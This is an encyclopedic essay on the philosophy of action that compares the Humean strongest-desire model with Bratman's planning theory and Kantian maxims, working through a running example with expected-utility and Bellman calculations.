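# Action from the strongest desire or from the agent's own commitment: two accounts of how agents act and choose among conflicting aims

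## What the dispute is about

The philosophy of action asks how doing something differs from having something happen to you, and how to explain what people do. One of its oldest disputes is about how a person gets from wanting to acting. According to the belief-desire model, a person acts because she wants something and believes that the act will help to bring it about. If she wants several things that she cannot have together, she acts on the strongest desire, given what she believes about her options. Two groups of philosophers think that this account leaves out a step. Michael Bratman and his followers hold that the agent must settle on a plan, while followers of Immanuel Kant hold that she must adopt a maxim, a principle that joins an act to the end or the circumstances for which she does it. Both groups deny that this commitment is just another desire.

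The belief-desire model descends from David Hume, who argued in 1739–40 that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Kant replied, half a century later, that an inclination moves a free agent only if she takes it up into a maxim. The modern debate starts with Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) calls the founding document of contemporary philosophy of action. Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason. In 1963 Donald Davidson argued that the reason for which someone acts is also the cause of the act. Many of his contemporaries thought that reasons could not cause anything, according to *Reasons, actions, and the will*. Bratman's 1987 book then put plans at the centre. The pure belief-desire version has since lost ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's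 *Action* describes it as much less popular than the general idea that mental states explain actions, though Neil Sinhababu defended it in a 2017 book.

### Actions and happenings

A person's arm can go up because she is reaching for a book on a high shelf, because somebody has lifted her wrist, or because of a muscle spasm. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses these cases to distinguish a person acting from something happening to her. She acts only when she reaches for the book, though her arm may move the same way in all three cases. In 1953, Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains if we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that she raises it.

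A common answer is that a purpose or a reason remains. This answer needs refining, because one event can fit several descriptions. In an example of Davidson's, someone flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. Davidson counted this as one action. The person intentionally flips the switch and lights the room, but does not intentionally alert the burglar. Alerting the burglar is still something the person did, since the same movement is intentional under another description. If a dizzy spell had thrown the person against the switch, the movement would not have been intentional under any description, so it would not have been an action.

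The dispute is about the things human beings do intentionally. These are a narrower class than actions in the broad sense, which include a cat stalking a bird and an ant building a nest, but not a fire consuming a log.

### Belief, desire and the two directions of fit

In ordinary speech a desire is a feeling, such as a craving or a longing. Philosophers in this debate usually mean something that need not be felt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. A woman who wants a mango may stay on the sofa because she wants that more, but other things being equal she will go to the fridge, the shop or a friend who has mangoes. A man who visits a tiresome relative purely out of duty also desires to make the visit in this sense, however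 little he looks forward to it.

The example of an agent who acts reluctantly, out of duty, does not refute the belief-desire model, because that agent may still want to act in the motivational sense of "want". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) reports a consensus that whoever intends to do something wants to do it in this sense. Bratman and the Kantians have to show that an agent who is set on doing something has more than such a want.

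The broad definition also creates a problem for the model's defenders. If every state that disposes a person to act counts as a desire, then "all action comes from desire" is true by definition, and the interesting question becomes whether all these states work in the same way. Some philosophers think they do not. They hold that a judgement that something is good can move a person without any prior desire, and that a theory which calls such judgements desires obscures this difference. Dennis Stampe gave a counterexample to the definition. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and the belief makes him so nervous that he becomes disposed to serve that way, even though he has no desire to double-fault.

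Philosophers usually say that beliefs and desires have opposite "directions of fit". A belief should match the world, while a desire moves a person to change the world to match it. Anscombe gave the standard illustration, though the phrase is not hers. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If eggs are on the man's list but not in his basket, the mistake is in his shopping. If the detective writes "eggs" and there are none, the mistake is in the detective's record. A belief is like the record, and a desire is like the list.

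A shopper's own list expresses what he intends to buy. Intentions therefore have the same direction of fit as desires, so any difference between the two must lie in something else.

The metaphor is also hard to turn into a definition. Michael Smith tried in 1994. Roughly, he proposed that a belief that it is raining tends to disappear when the person has a perception that it is not raining, whereas a desire for rain tends to survive that perception and dispose her to bring rain about. In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) raised a dilemma about what counts as a perception. If perceiving that it is not raining includes believing it, the definition of belief is circular. If the perception is only an appearance, many beliefs survive it. For example, an experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road still believes the road is dry.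 Some desires also fail the test because they do not survive, as when a fair-weather fan stops wanting her team to win once it begins to lose.

One can fall back on a claim about norms, that beliefs ought to change to fit the facts and desires need not. Sobel and Copp reply that this presupposes the difference it is meant to explain, between states that can be true and states that can only be satisfied. These objections do not prevent us from sorting clear cases, but they do more damage to a further use of direction of fit. As *Direction of Fit* (2013) explains, some philosophers have hoped to use it to support Hume's claim that no belief can motivate by itself, and a metaphor is not enough to support that claim.

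### Three uses of "intention"

Anscombe opened her book by introducing intention under three headings, and nearly everyone since has kept them. The first is intention for the future, as when a woman intends on Monday to paint her fence on Friday. The second is the intention with which someone acts, as when she drives into town on Friday with the intention of buying paint. The third is intentional action, as when she is painting the fence an hour later. Anscombe thought it implausible that the word simply has different meanings in the three cases, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

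A person can intend to do something in the future without taking any action, as when someone intends to review a book but has not yet opened it. Davidson called this pure intending. It is also disputed whether a person can do something intentionally without intending it. Anscombe imagined a man who pumps water into the cistern of a house. He knows that the water is poisoned, does not care either way, and keeps pumping because it is his job. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires their harm. Anscombe's own treatment suggests otherwise, because "I was only doing my job" is not among the answers by which she marks an action as intentional.

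A philosopher's starting point does much to shape the resulting theory. Anscombe began with intentional action. So did Davidson in 1963, when he treated stating the intention with which someone acts as redescribing the act in the light of a desire and a belief, not as naming a further state of mind. He later conceded that this left no room for pure intending. Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) argued for starting with intentions for the future, because they are typically parts of larger plans. Bratman complained that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had obscured this by classing them as "bare intention". He has a point about the effect of examples. A desire and a belief seem to be enough when the typical action is flipping a switch, but less so when it is a holiday that somebody has to book in March and take in August.

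### Cause, ownership and rationality

Much of the argument between the two sides goes wrong because they don't separate three questions. What caused the action? Was it the agent's own, something she stood behind and did not merely undergo? And was it rational? Suppose a smoker has concluded that she ought to quit, but lights another cigarette. Her desire to smoke, with her belief that this is the way to do it, may well have caused the action. Whether the action was fully her own is less clear, since she may regard the craving as alien to her. By her own judgement of what was best, it was not rational.

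The belief-desire model mainly explains what causes people to act. Its defenders can extend it to rationality by treating the strengths of desires as weights and calling an act rational if it best serves the weighted desires. But they then use the same formula to predict what a person will do and to judge what she should do, which makes it easy to confuse the two. Kantians are mainly concerned with what makes an action the agent's own, meaning what she contributes beyond the inclinations she finds in herself.

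Bratman's planning view, in its original form, is mainly about rationality. His basic observation is that a man can want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, knowing that he cannot do both, without being irrational, but he is irrational if he intends to do both. Bratman also claims that intentions are distinct states that guide conduct, which bears on what causes action. In later work he turned to self-governance, and so to what makes an action the agent's own.

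The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes an exchange that shows what happens when the questions are run together. David Velleman argued in 1992 that an agent can always disown the desires and beliefs that cause her action, and concluded that the causal account leaves the agent out. Alfred Mele answered in 2003 that an agent who acts on a motive she disowns still takes part in what she does, though defectively, and that the causal account was always a theory of intentional action, not of human action at its best. Mele's answer seems right about the smoker, who did light the cigarette. But it saves the theory as an account of causes by giving up the claim that it also explains ownership, which was Velleman's concern.

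### How much the rivals claim

The Kantian thesis is the bolder of the two views. It holds that a free agent never acts without a maxim, whether she is taking a biscuit from the tin or choosing a career. She may have a strong inclination to take the biscuit, but on this view the inclination does not move her until she has made having the biscuit her reason.

Bratman claims less, because he allows that people can act on the spur of the moment without a plan, as when someone catches a ball that a friend has unexpectedly thrown. He thinks they need plans to organise their conduct over weeks and years and to coordinate it with other people's. In 1984 he still held that anyone who does something intentionally must intend something, though not necessarily the thing done. This is a much weaker requirement than having a plan for each act, let alone a principle.

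This difference determines what counts as evidence. One clear case of a free action without a maxim would refute the Kantian thesis but not Bratman's view. A cat's pounce is not such a case, because Kant's claim is about free agents. Proving that plans are useful would not show that someone who takes a biscuit acts on a maxim. Defenders of the belief-desire model therefore need a different reply to each view. They can grant Bratman that people need plans, then argue that a plan is itself made of desires and beliefs. They have to answer the Kantian by arguing about the simplest actions.

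### Mara's Saturday

In an invented example, Mara, a translator, has a free Saturday. She wants to meet a translation deadline, and she also wants to spend a day at the lake with her sister. The first desire has strength 10 and the second has strength 7, on a scale where only the ratios matter. She believes that her chance of meeting the deadline is 0.9 if she works on Saturday and 0.3 if she does not. The chance of the day at the lake is 0.9 if she goes and 0 if she does not. She cannot both work and go to the lake.

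A belief-desire theorist needs only these figures for the case, since they give how strongly Mara wants each thing and how far she believes each action would raise her chance of getting it. Bratman would also want to know whether Mara had already decided earlier in the week what to do with her Saturday, which the figures leave out. A Kantian would say that neither desire, whether its strength is 10 or 7, moves her until she makes its object her reason for spending the day as she does.

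## Action as the outcome of the strongest desire

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argued that reason alone produces no motive, so virtue cannot be a victory of reason over passion, as moralists of his day often described it. Reasoning either works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or discovers what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts to learn how much he owes, but the total moves him to pay only if he cares about settling his debts. Likewise, knowing that a road leads to the next village moves only someone who wants to get there. Hume therefore called reason "the slave of the passions", able only to steer a motive that comes from elsewhere.

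*A Treatise of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu 2008) separates two claims. The first is that every action requires a desire, and no other state of mind except a belief about means. The second is that reasoning can give a person a new desire only if an older desire is among its premises. Someone could accept the first and reject the second by holding that every action requires a desire but that reasoning alone produces some of those desires.

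The simplest evidence for Hume's view is that people with the same beliefs can act differently. Two friends can read the same weather forecast and agree on all the facts, yet one goes to the coast while the other stays in. This shows that beliefs alone do not determine what a person does, but the missing element might be a plan or a principle rather than a desire.

### The difference a cause makes

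Hume took it for granted that passions cause actions. The best-known defence of this view is the 1963 essay that opens Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson called the reason for which someone acts a "primary reason", which consists of a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include wants and urges, and also moral views, aesthetic principles and social conventions, so far as these incline a person to act. A person can have a pro attitude towards an action without judging it worthwhile. Davidson gives the example of a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never thinks, even when he gives in, that it would be worth doing.

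The argument that reasons cause actions starts from the difference between having a reason to act and acting for that reason. A man who wants to lose weight and thinks that exercise will help may still exercise for some other reason, perhaps to see a friend at the gym. According to Davidson, he exercises *because* he wants to lose weight only if the want and the belief cause him to exercise.

Davidson's opponents thought that a reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar pattern. A. I. Melden's example was a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. We understand the movement once we know that he is approaching the turn, that he ought to signal and that he knows how. Davidson replied that all of this could be true even if the driver raised his arm for a different reason, such as to wave to someone. We can therefore know that the driver had a reason to raise his arm without knowing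 whether he raised it for that reason.

This is more a challenge than a proof. Davidson himself said that the best argument for the causal scheme was the lack of a satisfactory alternative. Most philosophers of action accepted the challenge, and *Reasons, actions, and the will* reports that many now regard the causal view as obviously true.

An obvious objection is that causation requires laws, but people's actions don't follow laws. One person gives in to a threat that another defies. Davidson answered that we can know that one event caused another without knowing any law that covers the two. Someone who sees a rock break a window knows why the window broke, though hardly anyone could state a law to predict which blows will break which windows. Some law must cover the events, but it may describe them in quite different terms. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes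 a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, the law that covers them would not be about newspaper pages. Likewise, the laws that cover human action might be laws of physics or neurology that make no reference to wants.

So one can hold that desires cause actions without holding that people always act on their strongest desire. Davidson pointed out in the same essay that citing a person's reason after the event leaves out the considerations that weighed against it. Predicting actions requires a way to measure the relative strength of competing desires.

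### From having a goal to having a desire

Davidson's pro attitudes include moral views, and some philosophers think that a moral view is a belief. The causal argument therefore leaves it open whether a belief could motivate without help from a desire. Michael Smith tried to close this gap. Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, confined his claim to motivating reasons, the states of mind that explain why someone acts, as opposed to the considerations that justify acting. His argument has three premises:

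1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to have a desire.

It follows that anyone with a motivating reason has a desire. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella and says she did so because it was going to rain. By the first premise, the rain explains her action only because she had the goal of staying dry. By the second, if she gets wet anyway, the world has failed to match her goal, and she has no error to correct as she would with a false belief. By the third, such a state, which disposes her to change the world, is what philosophers mean by a desire.

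The second and third premises rely on direction of fit, so the difficulties that Sobel and Copp raised apply to them too. Petersson (2000) defends the belief-desire model in *Belief & Desire*, but he adds further problem cases for direction of fit. One comes from Hume, who observed that the absence of what we love sometimes weakens our affection. Another is a desire that persists when we have what we want, such as the desire to remain in a pleasant state. Petersson suspects that the direction-of-fit metaphor attracts defenders of the model because it suits a view of rationality on which our most basic desires are not judged against any fact.

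Even without these problems, the argument may not establish Hume's conclusion. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation (1987)*, a reply in the same journal, objected that Smith had missed the central issue between the two sides and had not settled it in Hume's favour. For instance, the premises do not rule out a state that is meant to match the world in one respect and to change it in another. A person's conviction that she ought to help a stranger might be both a belief about what is right and a drive to help.

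Thomas Nagel had raised a deeper objection in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He granted that whoever acts intentionally has a desire to do so, but he distinguished desires that simply come over us, such as hunger, from desires we have for a reason, such as a hungry person's desire to go shopping when she finds the fridge empty. Her reason involves another desire, her hunger, but Nagel argued that this need not always be so. Suppose a woman of thirty learns that she will need expensive dental treatment at forty, and starts saving. On Nagel's view, the thought of her future need moves her directly. To say that she wants to save only records that the thought has moved her, so the desire does not explain her motivation.

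The objection is compatible with Smith's conclusion, since the woman does have a desire, but it removes the support that this conclusion seemed to give Hume. One can think that a desire accompanies every action and still deny Hume's claim that reason is the "slave of the passions", as Smith's later position illustrates. Sinhababu explains that in *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith held that a belief about what one would want if one were fully rational can produce the corresponding desire in a rational person, without help from any earlier desire. Looking back on that book many years later, Smith still accepted a version of moral rationalism.

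Humeans reply to Nagel by looking for the earlier desire. According to Sinhababu, reasoning creates a desire for a means only by combining a desire for an end with the belief that the means would make the end more likely. On this account, the saver already cared how her life would go. The Humean should have evidence for that desire, since it would be too easy to assume one whenever the theory requires it.

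Stephen Darwall's story of Roberta is a useful test. Roberta, a sheltered student, sees a film about the plight of textile workers and decides to support a boycott. Darwall thought she need not have had any prior desire that would explain her decision. Sinhababu replies that desires bring displeasure when we learn that their satisfaction is less likely than we thought, so Roberta's dismay at the film is what we should expect if she already wanted people not to suffer. Her dismay is some evidence of a prior desire, though Nagel could answer that she felt it because she had just recognised a reason to help. Sinhababu treats his claim about the origin of desires as a contingent truth about human beings, to be judged by how well it explains cases like this one. That seems right, and it means that Smith's three premises cannot establish the claim.

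### How a conflict comes out

A desire for something has little effect on what a person does if she thinks that nothing she can do will help to bring it about. The model therefore needs a measure that combines desires with beliefs. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, a paper which also argues that intentions consist of desires and beliefs, gives this one:

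*motivational force = strength of the desire × rise in the probability of satisfying it*

Where two desires favour different actions, the agent does what the greater force favours.

For Mara's desire to meet her deadline, the formula gives a force of 10 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 6.0 in favour of working on Saturday. For her desire to spend the day at the lake, it gives 7 × (0.9 − 0) = 6.3, so she goes. If a worse forecast lowers her chance of a proper day at the lake to 0.8, the force of that desire drops to 7 × 0.8 = 5.6 and she stays home to work.

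When the forecast is good, Mara acts on the weaker of her two desires. She wants to meet the deadline more, but her choice makes less difference to whether she meets it, because she has some chance of doing so anyway. The slogan that people act on their strongest desire is accurate only if "strongest" means having the most influence on a particular choice.

Forces in favour of the same action add up. Suppose Mara would also like a swim, this desire has strength 1, and she will get her swim if the day at the lake comes off. Under the bad forecast this adds 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, bringing the total for the lake to 6.4, which is more than 6.0, so she goes after all. But the same desire counts only once. If Mara wants to catch the 9.15 train only because it will take her to the lake, then, as Sinhababu notes for desires of this kind, its force is just the force of the desire it serves.

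The calculation is a version of expected utility, the standard measure in decision theory. To find the expected utility of an action, one takes each outcome it might have, multiplies the outcome's value to the agent by its probability given the action, and adds up the results:

*EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)*

Here *a* is the action, *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, *P* is the agent's degree of belief and *U* is the value she places on an outcome. If the values of Mara's two aims add, working has an expected utility of 10 × 0.9 = 9.0, and going to the lake under the good forecast has an expected utility of 10 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.9 = 9.3.

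| Option | Motivational force | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Work on Saturday | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Lake, good forecast | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| Lake, bad forecast | 5.6 | 8.6 |

The two columns differ by 3.0 in every row, which is the value of the 0.3 chance Mara has of meeting the deadline whatever she does. The formula for force leaves this value out, which does not change the ranking.

Probabilities also let the model explain gambles. Sinhababu (2011), in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, considers someone who pays a dollar for a one per cent chance of 500 dollars. She buys the chance because it is worth five dollars on average. We cannot explain the purchase by a belief that it will get her the money, since she does not believe that she will win.

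Many choices matter mainly because of the further choices that they open or close. A Markov decision process represents these as a series of states. In each state the agent picks an action, receives some reward, which may be zero or negative, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the present state and the action. The value of a state, *V(s)*, satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

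*V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]*

The value of a state is the value of the best action available in it. An action's value is its immediate reward, *R*, plus the average value of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The number γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

Suppose that on Friday evening Mara can stay at home or take a train to her sister's town. If she stays, she will still have both options on Saturday, and under the good forecast the better of them is worth 9.3. If she takes the train, she can no longer work on Saturday, but she won't risk missing a connection in the morning, and her chance of the day at the lake rises to 0.95. That Saturday is worth 3.0 + 7 × 0.95 = 9.65. There is no reward on Friday itself and γ is set at 1, so she reasons backwards from the values of the two Saturdays and takes the train.

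Such an agent can look as far ahead as she likes, but an earlier decision has no weight of its own for her. Mara's resolution on Thursday to work affects Saturday's calculation only through what it has changed, such as her sister's arrangements or the amount of translation left to do.

### What "strongest" could mean

"People always act on their strongest desire" can sound like a truism or a bold psychological claim, depending on how one measures strength. If strength means felt intensity, the claim is false. A man who gets out of a warm bed to work may feel the pull of the bed much more keenly than any enthusiasm for the work. Hume allowed for this with his distinction between calm and violent passions. On Sinhababu's reading, a passion that becomes violent is felt more intensely and motivates more strongly, but a much stronger passion can still outweigh it while remaining calm. He thinks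 this happens when people act resolutely.

A desire's strength might instead mean how highly the agent ranks it in judgement. The claim is false on this reading too if people ever knowingly do what they think is worse.

The remaining option is to take a desire's strength as its causal force, meaning its power to produce action. On this reading, the claim that people act on their strongest desire may be safe from counterexamples only because it is empty. In his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), Thomas Reid asked how we can tell which of two motives is stronger. If the only test is which one prevails, then "the strongest motive always prevails" means only that the motive that prevails prevails. Reid considered other tests, such as how hard a motive is to resist or how much weight it deserves in the agent's judgement, and he thought that by these tests people sometimes act on the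 weaker motive. Davidson made a similar complaint in 1973 about a proposed law of action that applied only to agents with no "overriding want". He could not see how to show that a want was overriding except by the fact that it overrode the others.

A defender of this account has to find signs of a desire's strength that are independent of the act it is meant to explain. Davidson pointed out in 1963 that desires show themselves in feelings and in actions other than those they give reasons for, and that people usually know what they want without watching what they do. Petersson imagines gossip that a man married a woman for her money, which we would believe more readily if he divorced her on finding out that she was broke. Sinhababu looks at how information would affect a person. News about how to meet old friends would move him a good deal, news about where to buy chewing gum less, and news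 about where to find Styrofoam not at all. These differences hold even while he is asleep and pursuing none of these things.

One can also do this with numbers. In the 1920s Frank Ramsey showed how to calculate the strength of a person's desires from her choices among gambles. If Mara is indifferent between a guaranteed day at the lake and a 0.7 chance of meeting her deadline, the strengths of the two desires are in the ratio 7 to 10. The model then predicts that on Saturday she will go to the lake if her chance of a good day there is above about 0.86, since 7 × 0.86 is roughly 6.0, and stay at home if it is lower. Her choice on Saturday was not used to measure her desires, so it could prove the prediction wrong.

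This seems a good answer to Reid, but it works only if the strengths of desires stay fairly constant from one choice to the next. If Mara stays at home when her chance is 0.9, a defender can suggest that she wanted the lake less that morning. But if he explains away every failed prediction like this, the claim is empty again. Otherwise it is an empirical hypothesis, which may have exceptions. Davidson described one kind, in which a person wants something and believes that a certain action is the best way to get it, but does nothing because she never puts the two thoughts together.

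### Acting against one's own judgement

Davidson gave the best-known modern statement of the problem of weakness of will in an essay of 1970. He counted someone as weak-willed if she intentionally does one thing while judging that, all things considered, another thing open to her would be better. (Richard Holton thinks that the name belongs to a different failing, that of giving up resolutions too easily.) Davidson found three principles convincing:

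- If a person wants to do one thing more than another, and believes that she is free to do either, then she will do the first if she intentionally does either of them.
- If she judges that it would be better to do one thing than another, then she wants to do it more.
- People sometimes act against their own judgement of what is better.

The first two principles together seem to rule out the third. If judging an action better makes an agent want it more, and wanting it more makes her do it, she could never knowingly and intentionally do what she thinks worse.

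Philosophers have often explained such cases by supposing that passion clouds the agent's judgement or takes away her control. Davidson thought this could not explain all of them. He imagined relaxing in bed after a hard day and remembering that he had not brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, one night will hardly matter, and getting up will spoil his calm and perhaps his sleep. He judges that it would be better, everything considered, to stay in bed. But the feeling that he ought to brush his teeth is too strong for him, and he gets up. No appetite is involved, nothing clouds his mind, and any sense of duty pushes him towards the action he judges worse.

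Davidson's solution depends on the form of the judgement. A falling barometer makes rain probable and a red evening sky makes dry weather probable. These statements do not contradict each other, because each relates a conclusion to one piece of evidence. Davidson thought reasons for action work in the same way. The fact that an act would be a lie counts against it, and the fact that it would save a life counts in its favour. Even a judgement that takes in all the reasons one has, such as the judgement that staying in bed is better given all these considerations, is still of this form. Action goes with an unconditional judgement that the act is better. The man in bed judges that staying is better given all his reasons, but judges unconditionally that getting up is better. He does not contradict himself, but he violates what Davidson called the principle of continence, that one should perform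 the action judged best on the basis of all the relevant reasons.

The reason with the greatest causal force thus need not be the one that the agent thinks best, as Davidson later summed it up. But because he kept the second principle, he had to deny that anyone could get up after concluding, without qualification, that it would be better to stay in bed. It is hard to see why weakness of will could occur just before this last step of reasoning but never after it. A belief-desire theorist may do better to drop the second principle and accept that people do not always want most what they judge best.

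Christine Korsgaard argued in 1997 that Hume's followers face a worse problem. If they hold that people always do what they most want, given their beliefs, and that doing what one most wants is rational, then they must conclude that nobody can act irrationally, except perhaps by holding a belief irrationally. Her example is Howard, who is in his thirties and will die before he is fifty-one unless he has a course of injections now. He understands the facts and accepts that many more happy years would be worth far more to him than being spared the needle, but he dreads the injections and refuses treatment. Howard is surely irrational, but if his refusal shows what he most wants, this theory implies that he acted rationally.

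In reply, Sinhababu distinguishes the force a desire exerts at the moment of choice from its lasting strength, which it keeps even when the person is asleep. How a person acts depends on the momentary force of her desires, while what it is rational for her to do depends on their lasting strength. The two usually agree, since lasting strength is the main source of momentary force, but seeing or vividly imagining what we want can amplify a desire's force. Howard pictures the needle far more vividly than he pictures being sixty, so his aversion temporarily overpowers a desire that has greater lasting strength. This effect is also why a smoker who is trying to quit may stay away from smoky bars. He wants to stop more than he wants to smoke, but he knows that the smell would make him light up.

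Mara could be in the same position. Under the bad forecast, her desire to go to the lake has a force of 5.6 and her desire to work has a force of 6.0. Suppose her sister sends a photograph of the two of them swimming there last summer. Mara learns nothing about the weather from the photograph, but it raises the force of her desire for the lake from 5.6 to 7.0. She goes, and her action is irrational judged by the lasting strength of her own desires.

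Korsgaard had anticipated this kind of argument. She thought that if people ought to follow what they "really" want when something else tempts them, this "ought" needs a basis, and that supplying one would go beyond reasoning about means to given ends. Sinhababu replies that he has not added any principle about what people should desire. But he acknowledges that he has to give up one version of a common Humean argument. Humeans have often argued that a reason must be able to motivate, that only desires motivate, and hence that reasons depend on desires. The version he gives up ties what is rational to what the agent is most motivated to do. He appeals instead to our intuitions about cases, such as that a recovering smoker has no more reason to smoke in a bar than while jogging, however much more he wants to smoke in the bar.

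Sinhababu's reply explains Howard well and shows that a Humean can allow for irrational action. It is less successful with Davidson's toothbrush example. If the man's desire for clean teeth is lastingly stronger than his love of comfort, and no vivid image affects him, then on Sinhababu's account he acts rationally when he gets up, although he judges that he would do better to stay in bed. The account can explain how people act against their lasting desires, but a person can act against his own judgement without acting against those desires.

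### When desires cause the wrong thing

The causal account also has difficulty explaining what makes a movement intentional. Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hand slips open. A desire and a belief that would give him a reason to let go cause him to let go, but he doesn't choose to do it or do it intentionally.

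Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Sometimes the deviation comes after the agent has acted. In Daniel Bennett's example, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. We can exclude such cases by requiring that the death come about roughly as the killer planned. This does not help with the climber, because the deviation comes between his state of mind and the movement of his hand. The belief and desire must cause the action "in the right way", and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is.

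Later causal theorists have suggested that the agent's states must guide the movement as well as trigger it. Someone who lets go on purpose opens his hand at the moment he picks, and could stop halfway if the other man found a foothold. The climber whose nerves loosen his grip has no such control. This distinguishes the two cases fairly well, but the explanation then depends on control over the movement as well as on the strength of the desire.

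## Intentions as plans that settle what to do

Suppose a man wants to play basketball this afternoon. On Bratman's account, this desire is only a potential influence on what he does, and he still has to weigh it against his other desires, such as the desire to finish a paper. If he intends to play, he has settled how to spend the afternoon. He normally stops weighing the game against the paper, and he goes to the court when the time comes. A very strong desire does not settle the matter, because he might want to play far more than he wants to write, and even expect to end up playing, without having made up his mind.

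In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman listed three facts about intentions that a theory has to explain. Intentions control conduct, they have inertia, and people use them as starting points for further reasoning. Someone who intends to take a taxi at six will normally at least try to get one when he sees that it is six. Until then he tends to keep the intention without reconsidering it, and he reasons from it, for instance about whether he has enough cash for the fare. Sinhababu accepts that his own account has to explain all three facts, and he believes that desires and beliefs can do so.

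### Why people decide in advance

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives two reasons why people often do better to decide in advance than to wait until it is time to act. One is that deliberation takes time and attention, which may be scarce at the moment of action. A driver approaching a busy junction can't compare three routes, but he can compare them the night before, and that earlier reasoning then determines which way he turns. The agent described by the Bellman equation works out the best action afresh in every state, but she doesn't have this problem because the equation leaves out the time and attention that the calculation would take.

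The other reason is coordination, with other people and with one's later self. Two friends can meet for lunch only if each can count on the other to turn up. A writer who gives up his evenings to write the opening chapters of a book needs some assurance that he will still be working on it next year, because otherwise the sacrifice is pointless.

People can often coordinate by predicting what others will do from what they want, but Mara's sister would find this difficult. Before Mara decides, her two desires are almost equally strong, so her sister would need to know the strength of each quite precisely to predict her choice. If Mara decides on Friday and says so, her sister can hire a boat without knowing how strong either desire is. This suggests that even the need for coordination depends partly on people's limits. Agents who could calculate each other's choices without effort would have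 less use for announcing decisions in advance.

Bratman calls the ability to settle on plans a "universal means" because it helps people pursue very different kinds of goals. The argument for having this ability therefore does not depend on what a particular person wants.

### Filling in a plan

Bratman explains how plans work with the example of a traveller who intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening but has not yet decided how to get from his hotel to the airport. His plan is *partial*, as most plans are. It settles the flight, so his wife can arrange to meet him, and leaves the other details open until he knows more.

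He cannot leave them forever, because his plans are subject to a norm of means-end coherence. If he still intends to catch the flight and believes he must arrange transport now or miss it, he has to settle on some transport or give up the flight. His intention thus gives him a problem to solve, which he would not have if he merely wished he were going home on Sunday.

The traveller's other intentions limit the solutions he considers. A limousine goes to the airport in the afternoon, but he has already arranged to spend the afternoon with an old friend, so he doesn't compare the limousine with the alternatives. Bratman calls this a *filter of admissibility*, which removes options incompatible with what the agent already intends. A taxi and a bus, both leaving after he has seen his friend, pass the filter.

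He weighs his desires only at this point, setting the speed and convenience of the taxi against its cost. A belief-desire theorist would recognise this weighing, but the traveller is comparing only two ways of getting to the airport, not everything he could do with his Sunday. If he chooses the taxi, that decision becomes part of the plan and limits what he can decide next.

The filter saves effort, but it can also exclude the best option. The limousine might be much cheaper than the taxi, and the friend might have been just as happy to meet in the morning. The traveller won't discover this if he never considers changing the appointment. Bratman can accept such losses, because he claims only that people with limited time do better with a filter on the whole.

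Desires still matter a good deal on this account. The traveller weighed them, among other things, when he decided to go home on Sunday, and he weighs them again when he chooses between the taxi and the bus. But they do not directly control what he does. His wish to save money leads him to take the bus only if he settles on taking it.

Desires also help justify the practice of planning. In 1992, Bratman assumed that practical rationality is fundamentally about satisfying rational desires. He thought an intention gives the agent a "framework reason", which affects the options she should consider and differs in basic kind from the reason a desire gives. The force of framework reasons depends on how well the practice of planning serves her rational desires. Ally, in *Action, Reason and Will*, accordingly describes the planning theory as an extension of the belief-desire model. This describes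 the theory's parts fairly, since Bratman keeps desires and beliefs and adds intentions, but it understates the disagreement, because he denies that desires and beliefs could play the role of intentions.

### Wanting both and intending both

In Bratman's terminology, an agent's intentions are weakly consistent if she could combine them all in a plan that does not contradict itself. They are strongly consistent if she could also carry out the whole plan in a world where her beliefs are true. If a man intends both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, his intentions are weakly consistent, because doing both involves no contradiction. If he believes he has time for only one, they are not strongly consistent. Strong consistency is required of his intentions but not of his desires, so he can still want to do both.

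Bratman explains this difference by the purpose of intentions. If the man tells his team that he will play and his editor that he will finish, both will rely on him, though he already believes that he must let one of them down. His desires do not commit him to anyone in this way. Continuing to want both is even useful, since he will know what to do with his afternoon if the game is cancelled.

Speaks (2004), in *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View*, points out that people can have conflicting intentions despite these principles, but are open to criticism if they do. According to the review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bratman's criticism is that someone who disregards the requirements on plans shows incompetence at reasoning about what to do.

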